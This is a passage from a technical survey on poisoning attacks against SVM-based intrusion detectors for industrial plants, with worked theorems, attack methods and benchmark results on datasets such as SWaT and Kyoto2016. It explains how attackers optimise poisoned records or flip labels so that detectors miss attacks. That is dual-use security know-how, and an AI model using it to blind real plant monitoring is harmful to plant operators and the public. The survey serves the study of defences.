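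The 0-1 loss can fail even earlier, because it adds up errors over both classes. Their Proposition 2 shows that V is also 1 when the attacker can alter as many records in total as the smaller class contains. Suppose a log has a million normal records and 500 attack records. The attacker overwrites 500 normal records, 0.05% of the log, with the values of attack records and leaves their labels as normal. A rule that detects the attacks now makes 500 errors on the overwritten records, and a rule that never raises an alarm makes 500 errors on the real attacks, so training may return either.

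Plant logs have this kind of imbalance. Park and colleagues fix the problem with a majority constraint, which limits training to rules that misclassify fewer than half of the records in each class of the altered training set. Among these, the rule with the fewest errors is used. In the example, the constraint excludes the silent rule because it misclassifies all 500 attack records.

Theorem 3 states that the constrained classifier has V below 1 exactly when the attacker alters fewer than half of each class. The rule that separates the original data errs only on altered records, which are fewer than half of each class, so at least one rule always satisfies the constraint. Any rule that satisfies it misclassifies fewer than half of the attack records in the altered set. On the original data, it can also misclassify at most the original versions of the altered records, which are again less than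 half of the class. The two shares add up to less than 1, and the same holds for normal records. Park and colleagues call this classifier maximally resilient because Theorem 1 shows that no classifier can do better once the attacker alters half of a class.

In the cleaned SWaT pool, with 54,621 attack records and 395,298 normal ones, the theorems put the smallest budget that gives V = 1 at:

| Training method | Altering attack records only | Altering normal records only |
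|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss without regularisation | 1 | 1 |
| 0-1 loss | 27,311 | 54,621 |
| 0-1 loss with majority constraint | 27,311 | 197,649 |

These budgets apply to the worst training set of that size, and only if a linear rule could separate the clean data without error. Park and colleagues suggest counting any errors in the clean fit as if an attacker had caused them. For instance, if the best linear rule misclassified 10% of the attack records in a clean log, an attacker would need to alter only another 40% of them to reach half.

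Kanamori and colleagues found a similar limit for the SVM that leaves out a share μ of the records. Its breakdown point is the largest share of bad records for which w stays bounded. This is a weaker guarantee than V < 1, but it also applies to data that no linear rule separates. If r is the share of the smaller class, the breakdown point can equal μ only when μ is below r/2, which is again half of the smaller class. In SWaT's pool r is about 0.12, so the SVM can withstand less than 6% of bad records. The setting ν, which has a similar role to the ν in the one-class SVM, must also satisfy ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ). With μ = 0.02, ν can be at most 0.18. With a larger ν, 2% of bad records can break the classifier even though the SVM leaves out 2% of the records.

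### How many errors remain

Theorem 3 guarantees only that the detector won't misclassify an entire class. Theorem 4 gives the worst score itself. For N⁺ attack records and N⁻ normal records, V is the larger of

min(2α⁺ + α⁻, α⁺ + (N⁺ − 1)/2) / N⁺

and

min(α⁺ + 2α⁻, α⁻ + (N⁻ − 1)/2) / N⁻

The first term in each minimum comes from counting errors. The rule that fits the original data makes at most α⁺ + α⁻ errors on the altered data, and the trained rule makes no more than that. All of the trained rule's errors could fall on attack records. It may also misclassify the original versions of the α⁺ altered attack records, for a total of 2α⁺ + α⁻. The second term replaces the α⁺ + α⁻ errors on the altered data with the most that the majority constraint allows.

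With 50 records in each class and 10 altered in each, the bound is 30/50, or 0.6. So for some training set, altering 20% of the data can make the detector miss 60% of the attack records. Park and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so no better analysis of the same classifier could lower it. They compare it with Kearns and Li's older result that no learning program can guarantee 90% accuracy if an adversary controls more than about 9.1% of the data.

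The bound is more useful for small budgets. If an attacker altered 1% of SWaT's normal records (3,953) and no attack records, the constrained classifier would miss at most 7.2% of the original attack records and raise false alarms on at most 2% of the normal ones. If the attacker altered only one attack record, the classifier would miss at most two.

In simulations, Park and colleagues drew 100 training sets from two bell-shaped clouds and altered each one in 100 ways at every budget, by moving attack records to the far side of the normal ones. The worst score at each budget never exceeded the bound. On the heartbeat data, the three kinds of classifier scored as follows:

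| Records altered | SVM | 0-1 loss | 0-1 loss with majority constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One, placed far away | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 16 positive and 21 negative, placed among the other class | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.595 |

The last attack altered 37 records in total, as many as the positive class contains, and by Proposition 2 the plain 0-1 loss can fail at that number. It altered 43% of each class, so the majority constraint still applied, but the constrained classifier misclassified 22 of the 37 positive records (0.595). Theorem 4's upper bound at this budget is 34. The attacker placed records at random among the other class, so a more careful attack might have come closer to that bound.

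### Solving the integer program

Counting errors makes training a much harder problem. Park and colleagues turn it into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each record i gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the rule may misclassify it and 0 otherwise, and a second variable eᵢ for the size of the violation. The program minimises the sum of all zᵢ, subject to

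eᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ h(xᵢ) and −δzᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ δzᵢ

where δ is a large constant, 1,000 in their experiments. If zᵢ is 0, then eᵢ must be 0 as well, so the record has to lie on its own side with a score of at least 1 in size. If zᵢ is 1, the record can have almost any score. The majority constraint adds two conditions, which limit the sum of zᵢ over the attack records to (N⁺ − 1)/2 and the sum over the normal records to (N⁻ − 1)/2.

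An attacker can still use distance against a classifier that counts errors. With δ = 1,000, no record may score below −999 for its own label, even if the program has already counted it as an error. In the five-reading example, if an attack reading is altered to −1,500, every line that separates the remaining readings with the required margin gives it a score just below −999. The program then has to discard the correct line, and with the majority constraint it has no solution, though the engineer can at least see that failure. Clipping prevents it if δ is large enough for the clipped range, so value limits still help a classifier that counts errors.

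This program is the slow classifier that limited the heartbeat experiment to 86 records. With one yes-or-no variable per record, 86 records allow about 8 × 10²⁵ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without trying each one, but one day of plant data logged every second has a thousand times as many records. Engineers could thin the log to a few hundred records, but this would discard most of the information about normal operation.

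The truncated hinge loss is easier to handle approximately. Kanamori and colleagues use a method that starts from some rule, finds the records that fit it worst, solves an ordinary convex problem that discounts them, and repeats until nothing changes. They point out that it guarantees only a stationary point, where no small adjustment to the rule lowers the objective but a very different rule might. In the example with five readings, if the solver starts from the ordinary SVM fit to the altered data, h(x) = 1, the worst-fitting records are the two normal readings, each with a hinge loss of 2. The method discounts them and stops, because the remaining records all fit perfectly. This leaves the capped objective at 2, although the correct line would lower it to 1.22. Starting from several different rules, including one fitted to a small set of trusted records, would give a better chance of finding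 the correct line.

Newer solvers are much faster. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version of the capped loss and updates only a small set of active records at each step. Its solver trained on 30,000 synthetic records with two columns in 0.031 seconds, while an older ramp-loss solver took 2,886 seconds. It also had the highest accuracy of six methods on two small datasets with up to 10% of the labels flipped at random. Yang and colleagues prove that their method always converges, but again only to a stationary point. A plant could run such a solver on a full day's log, which the integer program can't handle, but it would lose the guarantee of Theorem 3, which assumes that training finds the rule with the fewest errors.

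## Poisoning records chosen by optimisation

Value limits and regularisation restrict the harm one bad record can do, but an attacker can still look for the most harmful record within those limits. Biggio and colleagues published a method for this in 2012 that treats the poisoned record as an unknown and solves for it.

### A search wrapped around the training program

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker adds one record xₚ to the training data, with a label yₚ fixed in advance. The attacker knows the training program and the training data, and has a second set of records from the same source, the validation set, to measure the damage on.

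The attack consists of two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary training, which fits an SVM to the log plus xₚ. The outer one belongs to the attacker, who chooses xₚ to maximise

L(xₚ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ h(xₖ))

where the sum runs over the validation records and h is the score function that the inner problem returns. This is the same hinge loss that training tries to keep small. The attacker uses it in place of the number of errors because it changes gradually as the record moves, while an error count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no hint of which way to go.

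Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker rarely knows the training data, and suggest using a substitute set drawn from the same source. Cinà and colleagues call this a transfer attack, and report that most poisoning attacks without full knowledge of the target work this way. Their survey also uses the two-level formulation to describe optimised poisoning attacks in general.

### How the boundary follows a moving record

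Testing every possible record would mean training an SVM for each one. The attacker can avoid this because the trained boundary usually moves smoothly when one record moves.

Suppose the attacker adds a fifth reading x, labelled normal, to the four-reading example (normal 0 and 1, attack 3 and 4, C = 1). When x lies between 1 and about 1.59, the margin runs from x to the attack reading 3, so the alarm threshold is (x + 3)/2. Raising x by 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.05. If the validation set contains an attack reading of 2.5, its hinge loss is 1/(3 − x), which grows from 0.5 at x = 1 to 0.67 at x = 1.5. The slope of this loss is positive, so the attacker increases the loss by moving x upwards.

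At 1.59 the weights of both support vectors reach C, and a different formula applies. Below 1, the added reading is a reserve point with weight 0, so moving it slightly has no effect and the slope is zero.

The same reasoning works with many columns. In a trained SVM, every margin support vector satisfies y h(x) = 1 exactly, and the weights of the two classes have equal totals. When xₚ moves slightly, the weights of the margin support vectors and the constant b have to change just enough to keep these equations true. If the added record lies on the wrong side of its margin, its own weight stays at C, and the changes solve

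Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Δαⱼ + yᵢ Δb = −αₚ ΔQᵢₚ, for every margin support vector i

Σⱼ yⱼ Δαⱼ = 0

Here j runs over the margin support vectors, Qᵢⱼ is yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), and ΔQᵢₚ is the change in Q for record i paired with the added record. With 20 margin support vectors, these are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. Solving them gives the change in every validation score, and therefore the gradient of L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

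The kernel enters the gradient only through its derivative with respect to xₚ. This derivative is xᵢ for the linear kernel and 2γ(xᵢ − xₚ)K(xᵢ, xₚ) for the RBF kernel, which is close to zero for records far from xₚ. Earlier attacks on kernel methods produced a point in the kernel's larger feature space, which an attacker may have no way to turn into a record. This attack changes the record's column values directly, so its output is a set of values that someone could write into a log.

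### Where the search stops

The attack starts from a copy of a record in one class and reverses its label. It trains the SVM, computes the gradient of the validation loss, moves the copy a short distance along that gradient, and updates the SVM. It repeats this until the validation loss stops growing appreciably. The steps have to be short because the gradient equations hold only while no record changes its type of support, and finding the longest safe step would take too much computation.

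This kind of search finds a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss, though a distant record might do more harm. The loss surface can have several local maxima because moving one record changes which others are support vectors, so the result depends on the starting point. If the relabelled copy starts too close to the class whose label it now carries, it can become a reserve point, leaving the search with no gradient to follow.

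Biggio and colleagues mapped the loss surface for a small artificial problem with two columns and 25 training records per class. With an RBF kernel, the search reached a peak that also gave the highest classification error in the mapped area. With a linear kernel there was no peak because the loss kept rising with distance, and the search ended in a corner of the square the researchers had set as its limit. This continued rise is the weakness behind the theorem of Park and colleagues, though here the limit on values stopped it.

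### One image in a hundred

The main experiment used greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images of 784 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and each validation set had 500 images. In the runs they present, adding one optimised image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

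The search began with an ordinary image under the wrong label, so the error at the first step shows the harm done by one randomly mislabelled image. The final error was much higher. The search also straightened the lower part of the 7 until it resembled a 1, and made the lower part of the 9 rounder, like an 8. Each poisoned image came to look more like the class it was labelled as, which makes it harder to spot than an unaltered mislabelled image.

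The 15–20% range comes from selected examples. When Biggio and colleagues added more images and averaged over several random training sets, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned images. It also varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small data sets.

Limiting pixels to between 0 and 1 did not prevent the damage, because an image with 784 pixels can still have a length of up to 28. With C = 1, the stability bound for regularised SVMs allows one such record to change a score by several hundred, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. Because there were more pixels than images, the SVM may also have classified all 100 original images correctly, giving a value of 0 on Park and colleagues' measure, while misclassifying one new image in six.

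### Choosing which labels to reverse

An attacker who can't write values into the log may still change labels, for example by marking real alarms as false ones. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022; first published in a journal in 2015) ask which L labels an attacker should reverse to do the most damage. The outer problem is again to raise the loss on the true labels, and the inner problem is to train the SVM on the data with the reversed labels.

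Labels are either +1 or −1, so an attacker cannot use a gradient to choose which ones to flip. Trying every combination is impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100. The problem is NP-hard, so Xiao and colleagues use approximate methods.

One of these programs searches for false labels that a new SVM would fit well and the original SVM would fit badly. Training on such labels moves the boundary away from its old position. The program holds the labels fixed and trains an SVM on them. It then holds that SVM fixed and compares the two SVMs' losses on each record under both possible labels. It shifts its budget towards the records where reversing the label most reduces the new SVM's loss relative to the original's. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, then reverses the L labels that have received the most budget.

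Another of their methods treats labels as continuous numbers, follows a gradient as in the 2012 attack, and rounds the results to +1 or −1. Yet another builds up groups of labels whose reversals reinforce each other, which a method that picks labels one at a time could miss.

In these methods, the attacker knows the whole training set and can change any label with equal effort. In a plant, the effort may differ greatly between labels. Reversing one entry in an attack timeline can relabel hundreds of consecutive rows, while the method might select a few hundred rows scattered over several months.

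### Cheaper attacks on linear classifiers

The gradient attack has to update the SVM after every step, and each search produces only one record. A 1% poisoning budget on a log of 400,000 records would therefore take 4,000 searches. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà et al., 2021) shows that, against linear classifiers, a simple heuristic often does as much damage as the two-level attacks, or more, with far less computation.

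The structure of a linear SVM makes this plausible, because a poisoned record with weight αₚ adds αₚ yₚ xₚ to the coefficients w. Once the attacker has found a harmful direction, they mainly have to move the record as far along it as the value limits allow. Biggio and colleagues' search did this, ending in the corner of its square.

### Kyoto traffic and the 25% threshold

The digit experiments suggest that poisoning 1% of the training data can be enough, but tests on intrusion data needed far more. In a Japanese technical report, *既存通信データセットに対する中毒攻撃を想定した敵対的学習データ生成の試行* (2021), Kuwayama (桑山), Shimada (嶋田) and two co-authors applied the gradient attack to Kyoto2016, a dataset of network sessions that reached decoy machines at Kyoto University. They used 12 numbers per session, such as its length, the bytes sent, and the share of recent sessions with connection errors.

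They trained a linear SVM on 50 normal and 50 attack sessions from November 2015 and tested it on 4,000 sessions from December. For poisoning, they turned each of the 50 attack sessions into an optimised record labelled normal, then added up to 50 of these to the training set. The figures are averages over ten repetitions:

| Poisoned share of training set | Accuracy | Missed-attack rate | False-alarm rate |
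|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9% | 27.9% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 29.9% | 11.8% |
| 24% | 77.4% | 34.6% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 47.2% | 8.2% |
| 32% | 59.1% | 78.0% | 3.8% |
| 33.3% | 53.0% | 93.0% | 1.0% |

Accuracy barely changed until the poisoned share passed 25%, then fell sharply. The false-alarm rate rose slightly at first, to 13.6% at a poisoned share of 4%, and then fell to 1.0%. An operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

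The collapse comes when there are about as many poisoned records as real attack records. At 33.3% there are 50 of each, the kind of tie behind Park and colleagues' Proposition 2. The optimised records apparently worked almost entirely by outnumbering the real ones.

Two features of the experiment help to explain this. The program optimised each record as if it were the only addition, so it did not account for the combined effect of the 50 records. Sessions also have only 12 columns, against 784 for the digits. A hundred sessions can determine 12 coefficients fairly well, whereas a hundred images leave most directions in pixel space unconstrained, and an attacker can exploit those directions with a poisoned image.

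The search could also choose byte counts and session counts of any size, but 桑山 and colleagues note that none of the generated records had wildly unusual values. This makes them hard to spot, but the experiment therefore did not test the distant records used in Park and colleagues' proof. The 25% threshold comes from one search on 100 sessions, and a better attack might need far fewer records.

### Records just inside the boundary

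*BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tests a method that needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the learning algorithm. The attacker knows the training data, can see how the detector classifies a record, and can add records each time the detector retrains, but can't change existing values or labels.

The program finds normal records on the outer edge of the normal data and calculates the outward direction for each. It moves each record in that direction until the detector classifies it as an attack, then moves it back by a third of the distance, and repeats this to get closer to the boundary. It keeps the points near the boundary that the detector still classifies as normal. Retraining the detector on these points moves the boundary further into the attack region, and the attacker starts again from there.

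Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds against several classifiers on three network datasets, adding poisoned records at a ratio of 0.07 to the normal training data. These are the accuracies of two kinds of SVM on held-out records:

| Dataset | Kernel | Before | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | linear | 98.1% | 93.0% | 72.8% |
| KDDCUP99 | RBF | 98.1% | 90.9% | 74.6% |
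| NSL-KDD | linear | 95.8% | 87.6% | 68.8% |
| NSL-KDD | RBF | 95.8% | 83.4% | 60.6% |
| Kyoto 2006+ | linear | 98.9% | 93.0% | 53.8% |
| Kyoto 2006+ | RBF | 98.2% | 90.7% | 53.6% |

The RBF kernel gave little protection. It limits each record's influence, but thousands of records near the boundary can still combine to move it.

The KDDCUP99 training set started with 2,000 normal and 4,472 attack records. If a ratio of 0.07 means that each round adds 7% to the current number of records labelled normal, these grow to about 5,500 after 15 rounds. About 3,500 of the 10,000 training records are then poisoned, or 35%. After five rounds the share is about 11%, and the linear SVM has lost five percentage points of accuracy. The amount of poisoning is therefore closer to that in the Kyoto2016 test than it appears from the ratio.

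Li and colleagues also attacked a detector based on a least-squares SVM, which replaces the hinge loss with a squared error. Their method lowered its detection rate more than adding random records that the detector classified as normal, or copies of real normal records, did. They did not compare it with the gradient attack. The accuracy figures are dated, since KDDCUP99 comes from a 1999 competition and NSL-KDD is a revision of it, but the gradual movement of the boundary does not depend on that old traffic.

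### Reversed labels in a simulated water plant

In a more recent test that more closely resembles a real plant, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025, *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*) simulated water chlorination and recorded about 3.1 million rows. They used 120,000 of these, half of them attack records, and kept four columns (temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and the voltage of the cold-water pump). They trained on 96,000 rows. A full kernel SVM was too slow, so they approximated the RBF kernel with a fixed set of random features and trained a linear model on those.

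They then reversed between 0% and 70% of the training labels in steps of 10 points, choosing rows at random in one version and those farthest from the boundary in the other. The second rule is a crude substitute for the search by Xiao and colleagues, and the hinge loss explains why it works. A correctly classified row with a score of 5 for its own label has no loss. Reversing its label raises the loss to 6, while reversing the label of a row near the boundary gives a loss of only about 1.

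Targeted label reversals began to hurt the detectors before half the labels were false, while random reversals did so only at a higher share. Targeted reversals also lowered recall faster than accuracy, so the detector missed more attacks. The SVM tolerated more targeted reversals than logistic regression did, and the two performed about equally well against random ones.

Random label errors had to be numerous to do damage because they largely cancel out. If 30% of the labels in every part of the data are wrong, the SVM can still learn the right pattern from the other 70%. Past 50%, it learns the opposite of the truth. In one of the team's random tests the SVM missed every attack record, as one would expect above that point. Error rates this high are useful for plotting a curve, but an attacker who could reverse half the labels in a plant's log would have little need for an optimiser.

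### Power-system tests that changed other records

Two studies of power-system detectors use the same family of optimised records for a different purpose. In *Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*, da Silva Júnior, Quincozes and colleagues trained an SVM and six other classifiers on two datasets. One has 116 columns of power-system measurements, along with log data, and the other describes messages inside electrical substations. The team altered only the attack records in the test set, so the experiment measures evasion and gives no poisoning budget.

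The attacker steals the training set, trains a neural network on it, and shifts attack records in directions that mislead the network. On the power-system data, the SVM's F1 score rose under both attacks, apparently because the changes that misled the network pushed the records further to the attack side of the SVM's boundary. The same could happen to an attacker who optimises poisoned records against a substitute model that differs too much from the target.

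da Silva Junior (2024), in *Análise do impacto de ataques adversários na detecção de intrusão*, the master's thesis that followed, did change the training data. He replaced 10% of the attack records with altered versions and kept their correct labels, in order to harden the detectors. In a test on the substation data, the SVM did considerably better than its baseline on attack records altered by the same method. So replacing 10% of a class can help a detector when the labels are right and the new records resemble what it will face later.

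### Data that are hard to poison

The same poisoning budget can do very different amounts of harm on different data. In *What Distributions Are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang, Tian and Evans analysed the best possible attack on classes with bell-shaped distributions. They proved that linear classifiers can resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class has a small spread, and the attacker has to choose records from a small region.

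The tank with the 100 mm gap between its class means has already shown the effect of distance and of the permitted range. An attacker who adds false readings, instead of altering real ones, does the most harm by putting the false attack readings at the bottom of the sensor's range and the false normal ones at the top. If the two classes are equally large and receive equal numbers of false readings, reversing the slope means enlarging each class by at least

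(gap between the class means) / (width of the permitted range)

For the tank, with its range of 1,000 mm, that is 10%. If the gap were 10 mm, 1% would be enough.

An attacker can do harm without reversing the slope, and the amount of harm depends on the spread of each class. Suppose the means are 3 units apart, the threshold lies halfway between them, and poisoning shifts it by 0.5 towards the attack class. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.3, the detector still misses only about 0.04% of attack records. With a standard deviation of 1, the missed-attack rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9%, because many more attack records lie close to the threshold.

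A plant's resistance to poisoning therefore depends on which attacks its detector has to catch. An attack that drives a tank level to the end of its range lies far from normal operation, and moving the boundary past it would take many false records. If an attack changes a reading by only a few millimetres, it lies close to normal records, and a small shift in the boundary is enough to hide it. Overall accuracy can stay high even when the detector no longer catches these small changes.

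## Attack records logged as normal in one-class training

A one-class SVM treats every training record as normal, so attack records in the log do harm whether an intruder put them there or nobody noticed the attack. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that network detectors trained only on normal traffic, including one-class SVMs, generally assume clean data. It calls that assumption unrealistic where operators collect the traffic from routers already in service.

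### How attack records get inside the boundary

If an attack record in the training set becomes a support vector, records that resemble it score higher. The cap of 1/(νn) on each weight limits this effect. With 1,000 training records and ν = 0.01, the cap is 0.1.

Suppose that a log holds 1,000 readings from one sensor. Nearly all of them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a few readings of 4 come from an attack that nobody noticed. With an RBF kernel and γ = 1, a reading of 4 has almost no similarity to any normal reading. Training then gives approximately these scores:

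| Readings of 4 in the log | Score of a typical normal reading (0.5) | Alarm threshold | Score of a reading of 4 | Alarm at 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.00 | yes |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.10 | yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.30 | yes |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 | yes |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 | no |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 | no |

If there are four or fewer attack readings, each gets the maximum weight of 0.1. Because all weights add up to 1, this weight comes from the normal readings, and the threshold falls. With a fifth, the attack readings reach the threshold. Further copies change nothing, because training gives the group only as much weight as it needs to get there. If the attack readings are instead three 3s and three 4s, the detector accepts everything from 3 to 4 as well as everything from 0 to 1.

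Five readings are 0.5% of the log, half the share that ν allows outside the boundary. The general rule for a group of nearly identical attack records, far from the normal ones, takes a few lines. Let ρ₀ be the threshold on the clean log and b the total weight of the attack records. The normal records share the remaining weight, 1 − b, so the threshold falls to about (1 − b)ρ₀, while the attack records score b. The two are equal when b = ρ₀/(1 + ρ₀). Since m attack records can have a total weight of at most m/(νn), the group gets inside when its share of the log, m/n, reaches

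ν ρ₀/(1 + ρ₀)

With ρ₀ = 0.68, the required share of attack records is about 0.4ν. The clean threshold ρ₀ is lower when normal operation is more varied or γ is larger, so fewer attack records are then enough to bring the attack inside the boundary. If ρ₀ is 0.1 and ν is 0.01, the required share is 0.09%. A 12-minute attack makes up 0.12% of a week of one-second records, so it would fall inside the boundary even though ν allows eight times as many records outside.

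If the log instead contained eight bad readings, all far from normal and from one another, each would score 0.1, below the threshold of 0.14, and the detector would flag all eight. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, trained a one-class SVM with ν = 0.05 on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, with each digit's label included in the input. The 20 images it ranked as most abnormal were mostly hard to read or mislabelled. Such errors rarely resemble one another, whereas the records of one attack on a plant usually do.

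Choosing a large ν lowers the maximum weight, but it doesn't always keep a group of attack records from being accepted as normal. An experiment in *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) used 200 points, 90% from a bell-shaped cloud and 10% from a second cloud some distance away. Even with ν set above 10%, the one-class SVM gave high scores to the second cloud and fairly good scores to the empty space between the two. This fits the rule above, since a compact group needs only a fraction of ν to be accepted. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a comparison on four public datasets from machine-health monitoring, concludes that the effect of contamination depends on the structure and distribution of the anomalies as well as their share.

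A large ν also causes more false alarms, but a small ν makes the boundary more sensitive to outliers. In a small artificial problem from Schölkopf and colleagues, a few stray points in one corner had almost no influence on the boundary at ν = 0.5 but did affect it at ν = 0.1. A plant that sets ν to 0.01 or less to limit false alarms therefore gives each bad record more weight.

*Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who picks anomalous records in the training set and moves each one part of the way towards the normal data. The boundary shifts towards the anomalies, so the detector later accepts real anomalies that it would otherwise have flagged. The moved records are also harder to spot than raw attack records.

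### How many attack records must end up inside

The rule for compact groups depends on the data, but for any data, at most a share ν of the training records can lie outside the boundary. If attack records make up more than that share, some of them must lie on or inside the boundary.

Ozbek and colleagues set ν to 0.01 and measured each budget against the size of the clean training pool. Adding 10% to N clean records gives 1.1N records, of which 0.1/1.1, or 9.09%, come from attacks. The SVM trained on a random 50,000 records. If these came from the contaminated pool, the numbers would be about as follows:

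| Budget | Attack share of training set | Attack records among 50,000 | Records allowed outside | Attack records that must be on or inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 495 | 500 | 0 |
| 3% | 2.91% | 1,456 | 500 | 956 (66%) |
| 5% | 4.76% | 2,381 | 500 | 1,881 (79%) |
| 10% | 9.09% | 4,545 | 500 | 4,045 (89%) |

At a budget of 1%, all the attack records could fall outside the boundary, but only if almost no normal records did. At 10%, at least 89% of the attack records are on or inside the boundary, even in the case most favourable to the plant. On these figures the one-class SVM should have failed badly in the benchmark, yet its F1 score fell by at most 0.068.

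### Eleven detectors on the SWaT log

Ozbek and colleagues compared 11 detectors, all trained only on records labelled normal. For ten of the detectors, they split the records at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation (setting the threshold) and 15% for testing, with the same share of attacks in each part. The training part had about 276,700 normal records. It also had 38,200 attack records, from which they drew the records used for contamination.

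The team contaminated the training data by injecting attack records at random, by injecting the attack records closest to the average normal record (similarity-targeted injection), or by adding noise to the features of some normal records. They used contamination levels of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 33 clean runs and 396 contaminated ones.

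After each run they set the alarm threshold again, choosing the value that gave the best F1 on the validation set, which they never contaminated. They then applied it unchanged to the test set. The SVM used an RBF kernel. This table gives the results, with the largest drop taken over all 12 combinations of method and budget:

| Detector | What it scores | Clean F1 | Missed-attack rate, clean | Largest F1 drop |
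|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How badly a neural network reconstructs 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data is around a record compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | How much the angles to 10 neighbours vary | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | How badly a neural network reconstructs one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
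| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Weighted similarity to the support vectors | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detector | How rare each value is in its own column | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to the nearest large cluster | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
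| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data after trimming extremes | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The detectors that scored highest on clean data generally lost the most. Random injection at one per cent cut the local outlier factor's score from 0.876 to about 0.40, nearest neighbours' from 0.848 to 0.34, and the angle-based detector's from 0.874 to 0.31. At their worst, these three scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than a detector that raised an alarm on every record.

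The SVM's lowest F1 was 0.746, compared with 0.768 for principal component analysis and 0.764 for the histogram-based detector, so it was among the most stable detectors but not the best under contamination. Ozbek and colleagues favour the SVM and principal component analysis for their balance of accuracy, stability and training time. The SVM trained in 17 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for nearest neighbours.

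Random injection did the most damage overall. Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at small budgets but became severe for the three neighbour- and angle-based detectors as the budget grew. Closeness to the average record is a crude guide to which records will pass for normal. If a valve is open half of the time, the average record shows it half open, a state in which the plant rarely runs. At the 10% budget, targeted injection inserted 72% of all the attack records available, so its selection could hardly differ from a random one.

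Feature noise barely affected any detector because the noise was small. Its standard deviation was 0.15 times that of each column, which widens the spread of the altered records by only about 1%. Ozbek and colleagues therefore caution that the result doesn't show that the detectors are robust to biased or persistent sensor faults.

### Why the SVM's score held up

The ν limit applies to the threshold ρ from training, but Ozbek and colleagues didn't use that threshold. If they had, the SVM trained at the 10% budget would have flagged at most 11% of the injected attack records. The test records come from the same attacks, so it would probably have flagged a similarly small share of them. Even with no false alarms, F1 would then be at most about 0.2.

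In the sensor example, training raised the score for readings of 4 only to the threshold of 0.41, while a typical normal reading scored 0.46. Raising the threshold to 0.42 would restore the alarm at 4 but would also cause false alarms for normal readings close to 0 or 1. Many attack records in SWaT were probably also just inside the boundary, with most normal records scoring well above them. If so, calibrating the threshold on labelled data could still separate the two.

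Nearest-neighbour detectors have no such limit. A random split of the SWaT log puts about 500 of the 720 records from a 12-minute attack in the training part and 108 in the test part. With 1% random injection, roughly six of the attack's records in the training part end up among the 50,000 on which the detector trains. A test record from that attack then has at least five near-copies in the training set, so its distance to the fifth-nearest record is as tiny as a normal record's, and no threshold can separate the two.

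### Limits of the benchmark

Ozbek and colleagues had labels for 67,500 validation records, including about 8,200 from attacks. A plant without labelled attacks can't tune its threshold this way and would have to use ρ or a part of its own log held back from training. The small drop of 0.068 therefore applies when the training data is contaminated but the validation set is clean and labelled. The team kept the validation data clean to separate damage to the model from damage to the threshold, and they acknowledge that this may be optimistic.

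A 0.068 drop in F1 can also matter more than it seems. On clean data, the SVM's F1 and missed-attack rate imply a precision of about 96% and false alarms on roughly 0.4% of normal records, or about 360 a day at one record a second. If precision stayed the same, an F1 of 0.746 would mean the missed-attack rate had risen from 29% to about 39%. If the missed-attack rate stayed the same, it would mean about 2,300 false alarms a day. Ozbek and colleagues place the SVM among the detectors with lower missed-attack rates under contamination, but they don't give its missed-attack and false-alarm rates for each condition.

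The SVM's score looks stable partly because the detector already missed 29% of attack records with clean training data, and adding more records of a kind it already accepts changes little. In the extreme case, the isolation forest's score did not drop at all, but it had been missing 42% of attack records from the start.

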